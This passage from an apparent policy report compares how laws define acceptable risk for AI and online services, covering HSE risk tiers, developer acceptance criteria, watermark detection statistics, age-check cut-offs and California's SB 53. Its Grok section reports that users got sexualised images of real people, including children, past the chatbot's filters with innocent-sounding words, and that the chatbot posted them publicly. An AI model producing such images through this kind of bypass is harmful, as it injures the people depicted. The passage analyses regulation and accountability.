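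| Tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million |

These figures are guidelines, not legal limits. In the middle region, the company must keep adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. In the top region, it normally has to reduce the risk or stop, whatever the cost. The figures therefore help prevent a very high risk from being allowed just because reducing it is expensive, which could happen under a test that only compared costs with benefits.

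A patient who needs urgent care once a year would face a risk of 1 in 10,000 from the triage tool described above, which is HSE's limit for the public. HSE did not write its figures for medical care, where patients are already in danger and might be worse off without the tool. But a provider could use a similar scale to show why it considers a risk acceptable, which would give an authority a specific number to dispute.

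Safety consultants, notably Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, have criticised how companies use the figures. One misuse is to compare a single hazard with a limit meant for a person's total risk. The figures cover only death, and nobody has an equivalent scale for unfair rejection by a hiring tool. A risk of mass casualties needs a separate limit because it can be tiny for each individual and still threaten thousands at once. For major industrial sites, HSE's guidance suggests keeping the probability of an accident that kills 50 or more people below 1 in 5,000 a year.

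### The EU court's ruling on the British test

The European Commission took Britain to the EU's Court of Justice because it thought the British test was too lenient. EU law requires employers to ensure safety "in every aspect related to the work", with narrow exceptions for unforeseeable or unavoidable events. The Commission argued that Britain had added another exception, for precautions that cost too much.

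The trade union research institute ETUI-REHS took the same side in *“Reasonably practicable” clause flouts the framework directive*. It described a roadworks accident in which two men died when they moved a 9.1-metre-high lighting tower into power cables 7.5 metres above the ground. A British court allowed the employer to argue in its defence that it could not have foreseen what the men did.

In June 2007 the Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's case, *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-127/05). It held that the EU directive did not make employers liable regardless of fault, and that the Commission had not proved that the British clause fell short of the directive. The ruling shows that a duty to "ensure" safety in EU law can coexist with a limit based on what is reasonably practicable. Providers can cite it to support a similar reading of Article 9, but it doesn't settle the matter,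 because the Commission lost partly for lack of proof and the court did not adopt gross disproportion as a test for EU law in general.

### Acceptance criteria in the EU code

The fourth safety commitment in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers that sign the code to write acceptance criteria in advance for each systemic risk they identify. The code names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For these four, the criteria must be measurable tiers based on what the model can do, with at least one tier above the model's current level. Developers must also justify why staying within their criteria keeps the risk acceptable.

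The code requires a developer to leave an "appropriate" safety margin when applying the criteria, but doesn't say how large it should be. The margin must account for the chance that the tests understated the model's abilities, that the model will improve after the assessment, and that someone will get around the safeguards. Suppose a developer places a model in its dangerous tier if it completes 60 percent of a set of hacking tasks. A new model completes 52 percent, but users of the previous model raised its score by 10 points with better tools. A 10-point margin brings the new model to 62 percent, so the developer must treat it as dangerous, but a 5-point margin brings it only to 57 percent, which keeps it out of the dangerous tier.

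The developer may develop, release or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable, both individually and overall. Otherwise it must first take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model, and then assess the risk again. A developer with no more safeguards to add must therefore not proceed if the risks are still unacceptable, but it decides for itself what level of risk is acceptable. The AI Office can argue that this level is inappropriate, but has no official figure to compare it with.

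### What three developers accept

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, each published acceptance criteria in 2025. The table compares some of them.

| Framework | Example of a criterion | Could an outsider detect a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | If a model could help novices make known biological or chemical weapons, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Rarely, because OpenAI decides what is sufficient |
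| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Extra safeguards apply once a model could help attackers enough to cause severe additional harm, and release depends on an internal review of the remaining risk | Rarely, because the estimate and the review are internal |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | The model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, and lies in fewer than half the cases in MASK, a public honesty test | Partly, because anyone can run the public test |

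Outsiders who test a released OpenAI model may find a way to make it give dangerous instructions. That would show that a safeguard had failed, but OpenAI could reply that the remaining risk is still small because the trick is rare or the instructions are incomplete. To prove a breach, the outsiders would need OpenAI's own risk estimate and a figure for "sufficiently". Google DeepMind's criterion is closer to a safety engineer's definition of risk, since it concerns the harm a model is expected to add. But nobody can observe expected harm directly, so an outside expert with a different estimate could show only that the two estimates differ.

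The xAI criteria are much easier to check, at least for honesty. If a released model lied in 60 percent of the MASK cases, researchers could report it within days, although xAI might dispute their settings. The test on restricted requests uses xAI's own set of requests, so outsiders can't repeat it exactly.

The xAI figures are also lenient, since a model that lies in 45 percent of the cases passes. If a model answers 1 in 20 restricted requests at random, someone who tries 20 times has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer. Real refusals are less random than that, but attackers rephrase their requests and try again. An outsider could confirm that a model met these criteria and still have good reason to think the remaining risk is too high.

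## Technical feasibility: marking and detecting AI-generated content

An acceptable-risk test can force a company to give up a product that no precaution makes safe enough. The EU's duty to mark AI-generated content is less strict. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires marks and detectors to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible", so a provider may sell an image generator even if its marks sometimes fail. But the provider must still meet each requirement as far as it can. For example, if no watermark survives every kind of editing, the provider must still use one that survives the common kinds.

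### Impossible, costly or unproven

A provider may want to leave out a measure because it is impossible, it costs too much, or nobody has shown that it works.

Some content can't be marked. Text copied from a chat window can't carry metadata, which is information stored in a file alongside its content. It can carry a watermark, a hidden pattern in the choice of words, but only where the model had a choice. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Newton's *Principia* where the next word has to be "Mathematica", so no watermark can be added there.

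The European Commission's guidelines don't require providers to use solutions that don't exist yet or aren't on the market. They also exclude single words, image captions and source code from the marking duty. A small provider without watermarking experts must still comply, but it may use a mark supplied by the maker of the underlying model or by a specialist firm.

Cost is a much weaker reason for marking content less thoroughly. The guidelines describe only narrow exceptions, such as a car's built-in navigation system, which can rely on metadata alone if its output can't leave the car. Strictly technical documents that only a limited number of staff will see may need no mark at all. Public chatbots and image generators don't qualify for these exceptions. A large provider would also struggle to argue that watermarking text is too expensive, because Anthropic reports that it has a negligible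 effect on speed and no effect on price.

Critics say the main drawback of watermarking is worse writing, because a watermark influences which words the model picks. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's marking code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Google DeepMind tested the effect on quality by giving some users of its Gemini chatbot watermarked answers, and found no statistically significant difference between users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked answers.

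The drafters judged forensic detection too immature to meet the Act's requirements. Forensic detection is software that recognises AI content without relying on a mark, for example from its style or from traces in an image. It could become compulsory later, because providers must update their methods as the state of the art advances.

### What the code of practice requires

The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, June 2026) turns the duty into specific measures. It concludes that no single technique can meet all four requirements for most content that spreads online. Companies that sign must therefore mark images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs with both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark in the content itself.

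Signed metadata is hard to forge and standard software can read it, but a screenshot of an image does not preserve it. A watermark stays in the picture, but only someone with the right detector can find it.

Free text needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens (about 150 words). Bontcheva said the drafters had discussed this threshold with major providers, so the companies that have to comply helped decide what was feasible. The threshold determines which texts need a watermark, but not how often a detector must find it.

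Signatories must also offer a free detector, although those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use. They may limit access to text detectors to verified experts such as journalists, researchers and regulators, because unreliable results could mislead the public. By 2 February 2027 they must make their watermark detectors work together. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), this is meant to spare people from running each company's detector in turn.

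Companies have to test their marks and detectors before release and regularly afterwards. The tests cover ordinary handling, such as compression, cropping, screenshots, paraphrase, and printing and scanning. They also cover deliberate attempts to remove a mark or copy it onto other content. An AI mark copied onto a genuine recording could make it look fake.

The code sets no pass mark for any of these tests. The glossary by Bontcheva and colleagues describes an error as wrongly classifying content as AI-generated, so the required "low error rates", read literally, cover false positives but not false negatives. Effectiveness has no numerical measure, because a solution counts as effective when people can access and understand the detector's results. A detector with clear but often wrong results would therefore count as effective, though it would fail on reliability.

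Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies may use their own. If one company tests its text detector on 1,000-word essays and another uses 200-word emails, the first could report far fewer misses with the same watermark. The code limits such choices by requiring tests under realistic conditions, on content of varied length and subject. Even so, an authority with both reports might not be able to tell which watermark was better.

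### What changed from the first draft

Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, in *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, had proposed stricter duties in December 2025.

| Subject | First draft, December 2025 | Final code, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic detection | Required of companies that supply models to others | Optional |
| Fingerprints or logs of past output | Required where the marks fall short | Optional, and never enough alone |
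| Free text | Watermark with no minimum length, plus a signed certificate of origin | Watermark above 200 tokens |
| Marks built into the model | Required of model makers | Encouraged |
| Accuracy | Low false positive and false negative rates | Low error rates |
| Making detectors work together | A shared detector or an equivalent, with no separate deadline | One of four methods by 2 February 2027 |

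The drafters made forensic detection optional because they considered it immature. Feasibility is a harder way to explain the vaguer wording on accuracy, because a company can easily measure its detector's misses by generating 10,000 marked images and counting how many the detector finds.

### How many flags are wrong

As in the newspaper's check of 10,000 images, the share of flags that are wrong depends on both the detector's error rates and how much of the content is AI-made. Suppose a platform runs a similar detector on a million items, of which 2 percent are AI-made. The detector catches 95 percent of AI-made items and wrongly flags 1 percent of human-made ones. It correctly flags 19,000 of the 20,000 AI-made items, but it also flags 9,800 of the 980,000 human-made ones, so about a third of its 28,800 flags are wrong.

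If 20 percent of the items are AI-made, the same detector produces 190,000 correct flags and 8,000 wrong ones, so only about 4 percent are wrong. In general, if b is the share of items that are AI-made, t the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of human items it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are wrong is

f(1 − b) ÷ [f(1 − b) + tb].

If 2 percent of items are AI-made, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 1,000, a tenth of the rate in the example, to keep wrong flags below 5 percent of all flags.

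Accurate flagging is harder for a watermark detector because it identifies only one company's output. If that company made a quarter of the AI items, its content would be 0.5 percent of the total. With the original error rates, the detector would produce 4,750 correct flags and 9,950 wrong ones, so about two thirds of its flags would be wrong.

Combining detectors, as the code intends, increases the number of false positives. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 1 percent of human-made items and their errors are independent, at least one of them will flag nearly 10 percent of those items. If 2 percent of all items are AI-generated, more than 80 percent of the flagged items would then be human-made. To reduce that share to 5 percent, each detector would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 10,000. A company that tests its detector alone could in good faith call a 1 percent rate low, even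 though detectors with that rate would make the shared system useless.

### How much text a watermark needs

A language model often has several suitable options for the next word, and a random number normally determines which one it uses. Anthropic uses a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, in which a secret key and the few preceding words determine the word instead. Someone with the key can check whether a text matches the choices the key would produce.

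Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the key marks half of the suitable words at each step as favoured. Human text will contain about 50 percent favoured words by chance, and watermarked text might contain 60 percent. In a 200-word text, the expected counts are 100 for human text and 120 for watermarked text. If the detector may wrongly flag only about 1 human text in 1,000, its threshold must be about 122 favoured words, so it catches only about 40 percent of watermarked texts. In an 800-word text, the expected counts are 400 and 480 and the threshold is about 444, so it catches more than 99 percent.

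Editing weakens the pattern. If rewriting reduces the share of favoured words from 60 to 55 percent, the detector catches only about 40 percent of texts, even at 800 words. When the pattern is half as strong, the detector needs about four times as much text to catch the same share.

Experiments with real watermarks show a similar effect. In 2023 John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland had people thoroughly paraphrase watermarked text. The researchers then needed about 800 tokens on average to detect the mark, with a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. GeekWire cites research of this kind to argue that paraphrase rarely erases a watermark if there is enough text. Anthropic says that replacing every word will erase it. The code's 200-token threshold therefore covers many texts whose marks may not survive much editing.

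GeekWire also noted in August that Anthropic had not published a false positive rate or said how many words its detector needs. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, which covers models released since then, gives neither figure. Without these figures, outsiders can't do the base-rate calculation for Claude's watermark.

A detected watermark does not prove that AI wrote the original text. In *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, Stan (2026) objects that the watermark flags text that Claude only proofread, which the Act exempts. Anthropic replies in effect that light corrections may leave too few marked words to register. Translation is a clearer example because Claude chooses every word, so a human author's article can come back fully watermarked even though the European Commission's guidelines exempt translation. The Act doesn't prohibit extra marks, but they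 make a positive result less informative.

### Images, video and content without marks

Image watermarks can survive ordinary handling, but researchers have defeated many of them with deliberate attacks. In 2025 Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner tested an attack on seven published schemes, without access to the detectors. The best scheme's detection rate fell to 43 percent. The same year, Fahad Shamshad and colleagues reported that their winning entry in a competition to test watermarks removed about 96 percent of them with little effect on image quality.

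Both studies used academic schemes, and the watermarks companies deploy may hold up better. Since feasibility depends on what the whole industry can do, a provider could more easily excuse a mark that fails against such an attack than one that disappears when someone crops a picture.

The evidence on detecting unmarked content differs between text and other media. In 2025, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago compared three commercial text detectors and an open-source one on passages of different lengths and genres. They proposed that each user set a cap on false positives before choosing a detector. Only Pangram met a cap of 0.5 percent without losing accuracy, and its miss rate was also close to zero. This casts some doubt on the code's view that forensic detection is immature, at least for text. Pangram can't show which company's model wrote a passage, but Article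 50(2) only requires output to be detectable as artificial.

Detectors for other media have done worse outside the laboratory. Nuria Alina Chandra and colleagues collected deepfakes that circulated online in 2024 and tested leading open-source detectors on them. A standard measure of accuracy was 50 percent lower for video, 48 percent lower for audio and 45 percent lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better but didn't match human forensic analysts. These tests predate the generators now in use, so a company relying on forensic detection would need new results for its own system.

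### Signatories and everyone else

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the code, and 103 of them had signed its section on marking and detection (European Commission, 2026). They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta had refused to sign the EU's 2025 code for general-purpose models. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Reinisch, 2026) presents the marking code as a continuation of the labelling Meta announced in 2024.

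Amazon, Apple, xAI and the image generator Midjourney are not on the list for marking and detection, though their content may still be marked. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026) names Apple among the companies Google works with on transparency across platforms.

Companies that don't sign the code may have to carry out a gap analysis comparing their measures with those in the code, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). A company that uses only its own watermark would have to show that one layer is as effective as two, without a recognised benchmark to test it on. Authorities would thus use the voluntary code as the standard for judging companies that chose not to sign it.

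Signing the code doesn't prove compliance, but authorities may reduce a signatory's fine for implementing it. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) adds that courts may use the code to judge whether a company acted reasonably. A claimant could argue that the code's detailed measures showed the company what good practice required.

Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that old and new systems have had the same duty since the grace period ended on 2 December. Anyone can complain to an authority about a breach. Providers don't have to mark content generated before 2 August.

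Anthropic has added watermarks to its older models, but warns that for six models the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes certain settings that control how the model picks words. Anthropic could argue that a mark that is reliable under all settings isn't feasible for models it designed before the duty applied. An authority could reply that Anthropic could block those settings, and would then have to decide how much developers need them.

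The same page describes only signed metadata for image files such as PNGs, while the code normally requires two layers of marking. The duty may not cover some of these files, because the guidelines exclude content that comes from simple data processing. A bar chart that Claude draws from a spreadsheet might be excluded, but an illustration it designs probably wouldn't be.

Ordinary readers can't yet check text for Claude's watermark. Anthropic offers its text detector only to selected organisations, such as media, researchers and regulators, and to some businesses. The code allows this for now, but someone who receives a suspicious 500-word message has to ask one of those organisations for help.

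### California's AI Transparency Act

California's transparency rules took effect in the same week of August as the EU's, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The state's AI Transparency Act requires providers of generative systems with more than a million monthly users to offer a free detection tool, put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and give users the option of a visible label. The Act doesn't cover text, where watermarks are least reliable.

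California's law is more specific than the EU code about what a mark must contain. The hidden disclosure must identify the provider, the system and its version, the time of creation and the individual item, as far as is feasible and reasonable. The EU code only encourages companies to name themselves and their system. But California's law is as vague as the EU code about performance. The disclosure must be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as is technically feasible, and the Act sets no maximum error rate for the detection tool.

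The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A violation lasting a year would cost about $1.8 million, far below the EU's maximum fine for a marking breach.

From January 2027, California will also regulate what happens to marks after content leaves the generator. Large online platforms will have to tell users when a file contains standard information about its origin, and must not knowingly remove that information where keeping it is technically feasible. The EU guidelines only encourage platforms to preserve marks. If a social network deletes an image's metadata during upload, the generator's provider may still have complied fully with Article 50(2), but viewers will have to rely on the watermark.

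## Reasonable steps: finding illegal content and underage users

Online platforms must find illegal posts and underage users among millions of people they don't know, which is harder than recognising AI images a company has marked itself. They rely mostly on AI classifiers, which judge from a post's content whether it breaks the rules, and on age estimation, which guesses a user's age from a face or an email address. Both make mistakes, and none of the four laws compared here sets an error rate at which a platform has done enough.

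### Four formulas

The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to take "proportionate" measures against illegal content, based on the risks each platform found in its own assessment and on its size and capacity. A hobby forum may therefore do less than a large network. Ofcom, the regulator, recommends specific measures in codes of practice. A platform that follows the measures in a code counts as complying, which is more protection than the EU's marking code gives.

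Ofcom can raise the standard by adding measures. Ofcom (2026) warned companies in September that they had only weeks to put in place measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) announced stricter rules in November.

For pornography, age checks must be "highly effective" at determining whether a user is a child. Ofcom's *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* lists methods that can meet this standard, such as photo ID, credit card checks and facial age estimation, and some that can't, such as asking users how old they are. Any method must also be technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair. *The Safety Net* (2026), a summary by the law firm Bristows, explains accuracy as getting ages right in laboratory tests, robustness as getting them right in real conditions, and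 reliability as giving similar results for similar inputs. A fair method avoids bias.

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from holding accounts. A court can fine a platform up to A$49.5 million for failing to do so. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, issued guidelines three months before the requirement took effect. They require platforms to have "a sufficient level of confidence" about a user's age but not to check every user, according to Information Age's *Social media firms not required to check all Australians' ages*.

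The US Take It Down Act requires "reasonable efforts" to find and remove known identical copies of an intimate image after a valid request. Platforms usually search for copies with hashes, short codes computed from a file. An exact hash changes if someone crops or compresses the picture. A perceptual hash stays similar, so it catches altered copies but sometimes matches unrelated pictures. The word "identical" suggests that exact matching could be enough. But the Act also protects platforms that remove too much in good faith, so they have little reason to avoid false matches, which harm people whose lawful photos are removed.

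Article 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess systemic risks at least once a year and adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. The article lists possible measures, including age verification and changes to algorithms. Because the measures must be effective, effort alone isn't enough, but the article doesn't specify how much a measure must reduce a risk.

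### Why regulators set no accuracy level

Neither Ofcom nor eSafety has set a numerical accuracy level for age checks. Ofcom's *Statement* describes an approach meant to be "flexible, tech-neutral and future-proof". Ofcom could have set a different figure for each method. A single figure for all of them would be awkward, because a face scan fails when a child looks old and a credit card check fails when a child borrows a parent's card. In March 2026, Ofcom and the UK's data protection regulator repeated the four criteria in a joint statement without explaining how to measure them, as PC Gamer's *UK regulators explain what highly effective age assurance* pointed out.

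Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Under 16 social media ban* reports that, under the Australian guidelines, each platform sets its own "acceptable error threshold" based on its risks, type of service and users. AEI's *Identifying under 16s for social media management* reports an earlier warning, from a government-sponsored trial of age-checking technology, that requiring one form of verification would be too restrictive. That is a good reason not to prescribe a method, but platforms could still choose their own method if they had to meet a minimum accuracy level.

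Both regulators reject some methods. The Australian trial found that neither self-declaration nor a parent's word was reliable enough on its own, so a platform that relies only on a tick-box fails in both countries.

### Choosing the cut-off for an age estimator

Suppose a pornography site uses a facial age estimator that is wrong by 2 years on average. If its errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, their standard deviation is about 2.5 years. The share of people aged a who pass a cut-off of c is then

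1 − Φ((c − a) ÷ 2.5),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The site can admit everyone who looks 18, or set a higher cut-off to allow for errors.

| Cut-off | 16-year-olds let in | 20-year-olds turned away | 25-year-olds turned away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 21% | 21% | 0.3% |
| 21 | 2.3% | 66% | 5.5% |
| 25 | 0.02% | 98% | 50% |

If ten 20-year-olds visit the site for every 16-year-old, raising the cut-off from 18 to 21 turns away about 23 more 20-year-olds for each extra 16-year-old it keeps out. Raising it again from 21 to 25 turns away about 140 more for each extra 16-year-old. Neither figure includes adults older than 20.

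An adult whom the estimator rejects under a stricter cut-off loses a minute and some privacy if they can show a credit card or ID instead, but loses access to legal content if they can't. A reasonable site would therefore offer a second check and use a cut-off well above 18. It would also limit repeat attempts, which adds almost no burden. With a cut-off of 21, a 16-year-old who could try ten times would have a 21 percent chance of getting in if the estimator's errors were independent. Errors for the same face are not fully independent, but lighting and make-up can change the result.

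A site that tests only its age estimator's average error can also miss unfairness between ethnic groups. If the estimator overestimates one group's ages by a year, 5.5 percent of that group's 16-year-olds pass a cut-off of 21, more than twice the normal share.

A cut-off of 18 is hard to call "highly effective" when a fifth of 16-year-olds get through. But the phrase doesn't determine which cut-off between 21 and 25 a site should use. Someone has to decide how many adults the site may inconvenience to keep out one more child, and neither the Act nor Ofcom's criteria set a limit.

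The choice is harder for an Australian social network, which has to separate 15-year-olds from 16-year-olds. Few 16-year-olds have a credit card, and the law forbids platforms from making government ID the only option, so someone the estimator wrongly rejects may have no easy second way to prove their age. An account is also less obviously harmful to a child than pornography. A "reasonable steps" standard could therefore justify letting more underage users through than a "highly effective" standard would.

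### What the fines were for

The largest penalty in this field so far is the €120 million fine that the European Commission imposed on X, Elon Musk's social network, in December 2025, partly because its blue checkmarks misled users about who was verified. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that this was the first penalty under the Digital Services Act and that the US government has asked to support X's court challenge. The Commission accepted X's proposed corrections in July 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). The fine had little to do with how well X protects users from illegal content and was not based on Article 35, so it doesn't clarify what "effective" mitigation means.

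Ofcom's fines come closer to the question. The table separates their grounds.

| Date | Company | Sum | Ground | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 4chan, a message board | £20,000, plus a daily penalty | Ignored requests for information | Refusing information |
| December 2025 | AVS Group, a pornography company | £1 million | Age checks that Ofcom did not consider highly effective | Measure too weak |
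| December 2025 | AVS Group | £50,000 | Did not answer information requests | Refusing information |
| September 2026 | Another pornography provider | £700,000 | Had no age checks | Doing nothing |
| September 2026 | The same provider | £30,000 | Did not answer a legally binding information request | Refusing information |

The provider fined in September has since introduced age checks, according to Ofcom (2026). A regulator can easily prove that a check is missing or a letter went unanswered without deciding how accurate a check must be. The AVS case did require a judgment about quality, but a regulator can find a method too weak without specifying the standard it should have met.

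In September Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into whether Aylo, which runs Pornhub, complies with its duty to keep children from pornography. A decision on such a large site could show other companies which checks are good enough, particularly if Ofcom publishes the checks' error rates.

Fines can also be particularly difficult to collect from overseas sites without UK assets, Ofcom's online safety director told a House of Lords committee (Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*). Ofcom can ask a court to block a site that keeps breaking the law, but not one that has only failed to pay a fine. A foreign site could therefore ignore its duties for a year, add age checks when Ofcom fines it, and never pay the fine.

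Regulators and companies sometimes negotiate numerical targets instead. In May 2026 X promised Ofcom it would meet targets for how quickly it reviews reports of illegal hate and terrorist content, including one based on a 48-hour limit. Ofcom is to receive performance data every quarter for a year (Ofcom, 2026). The first report showed faster reviews, but Ofcom still had concerns about how effectively X removes illegal content, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*. A review target measures only speed, so a moderator could meet it by immediately rejecting every report.

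Australia's best-known figure is the roughly 4.7 million accounts that platforms had removed or restricted under the new age limit, which the government announced in January 2026. It shows that platforms acted, but it has a similar weakness because it doesn't measure how many under-16s kept their accounts or how many older users lost theirs. In the United States, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove copies only since 19 May 2026, so there has been little time for a contested case about "reasonable efforts".

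### The Grok sexual-image case

The most prominent test of these duties began on 23 and 24 December 2025, when xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, added an "Edit Image" option to pictures on X, including pictures of other people. Grok could already edit photos, and a July upgrade had made it better at preserving the face of the person shown. Users soon found that innocent-sounding words such as "paint" or "floss" could get sexualised images of real people past the filters, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). When they sent such requests to Grok's public account, it posted the results publicly.

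The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material, though some may not meet the legal definition. The companies had much less complete figures. By March, X had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada, and xAI had no reliable way to count such images in its separate Grok app.

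X and xAI began investigating on 28 December. On 8 January they blocked sexualised images of real people on Grok's public account and limited its image generation to paying users. They extended the block to the other versions of Grok on 14 January. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked the chatbot. Authorities elsewhere opened cases.

| Authority | First formal step, 2026 | Latest known result |
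|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | 12 January | Investigation of X open, narrowed in October |
| California Attorney General | 14 January | Investigation opened; demand on 16 January that xAI stop; no finding known |
| Canada's privacy commissioner | 15 January | Violations found in June, no fine |
| European Commission | 26 January | Investigation of X open |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | 3 February | Investigation of X and xAI opened; no finding known |
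| Amsterdam District Court | 26 March | Order to stop, with daily penalties |

Canada's commissioner gave the most detailed account of the missing precautions. The companies should have built strong safeguards before launch. xAI had assessed Grok's privacy risks but had not separately assessed the public account, which published its images automatically. It had also rated the occasional generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk because of its existing safeguards. These included keyword filters and lists of known abuse images. A list of known images can't catch one that Grok has just created, and users avoided the keywords.

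The commissioner also objected that the companies took more than ten days to introduce their main technical fixes. X later reported that unwanted sexual content from Grok had fallen by about half. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada considered this insufficient, partly because X did not explain what the original total was. If it was the nonprofit's estimate of 3 million images in 11 days, half would still be about 136,000 images a day.

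Grok also never checked whether the people shown had consented. The commissioner accepted that such a check might be impractical for a general chatbot, but held that a company can't reduce its duty by citing a difficulty it created. A company that can't check consent needs safeguards that effectively prevent the images. This is stricter than the EU's marking duty, which allows some failures.

The Amsterdam court was stricter still. PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* reports that Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that fights online abuse, had shown that Grok would still make an undressing video without checking consent. The case depended on whether the companies had made such images impossible, according to Tech Policy Press' *Dutch court orders X, Grok to stop AI-generated sexual abuse content*. Under that test, one successful attempt can outweigh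 many safeguards.

The court ordered xAI to stop generating or distributing such images and barred X from offering Grok while it could still produce them. Each day of non-compliance costs €100,000, up to a total of €10 million, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The penalty therefore stops growing after 100 days, at a total that a large company might be able to afford.

The European Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and mitigated the risks of adding Grok to its platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok was either part of X or a related system, so X had to assess it. If she is right, the Commission could find a breach without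 deciding how good Grok's filters had to be.

Ofcom has not yet identified a missing precaution that led to the Grok images. It did find that accounts that had not proved their age could see some age-restricted pornography on X. This problem was not directly related to the Grok reports, and X fixed it immediately. Ofcom then set aside the child-protection duties, without making a finding on them, to concentrate on illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom had already decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this investigation. A British case against X can therefore examine how the platform handled Grok's images, but not directly how xAI built the model.

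California's Attorney General demanded that xAI put an immediate end to the images (*Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). The UK's data protection regulator is investigating how X and xAI processed personal data (ICO, 2026).

In June Canada's privacy commissioner recommended that the companies suspend Grok's image tool until they could show that their safeguards worked. They refused, saying they were taking "all reasonable steps", but agreed to annual independent audits and regular monitoring for sexualised deepfakes. The commissioner recognised that the safeguards had improved but did not consider the problem resolved, because the companies had not shown that the safeguards were effective. He cannot fine them or order a suspension, and his office used the case to ask for both powers.

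## Safety frameworks that companies write and must then follow

A duty to take reasonable steps leaves the company and the regulator to argue afterwards about which steps were reasonable. California's SB 53 is meant to settle part of that argument in advance. It requires the largest AI developers to publish and then follow a frontier safety framework, which describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risks from their most capable models. New York's RAISE Act will require the same from January 2027.

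### SB 53 step by step

The developer must first write a framework describing how it "approaches" each of ten topics listed in the statute, which Public.Law reproduces. The topics include the capability thresholds at which a model could become dangerous, the resulting safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased models against theft, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around human oversight. A framework that never mentions outside assessors breaks the law, but one that describes using them only occasionally probably doesn't.

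The developer must then follow its framework. When it releases a new model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments, their results, any role outside evaluators played and the other steps it took under the framework. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. It may black out parts of the published documents, for example to protect trade secrets or security, but it must explain why and keep the full text for five years.

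A developer can change its framework at any time. After a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute doesn't require the justification to be good. It also seems to let a developer relax a rule on 1 March, release a model under the relaxed rule on 10 March and publish the change on 31 March. But a court might object that on 10 March the developer still had to comply with the old framework, because that was the published one.

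Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, and large developers may not misstate their compliance with their frameworks. The statute exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless statement can still be a violation. Because the exemption covers only statements, a developer that sincerely misread its own framework might escape a penalty for saying it had complied but still owe one for not complying.

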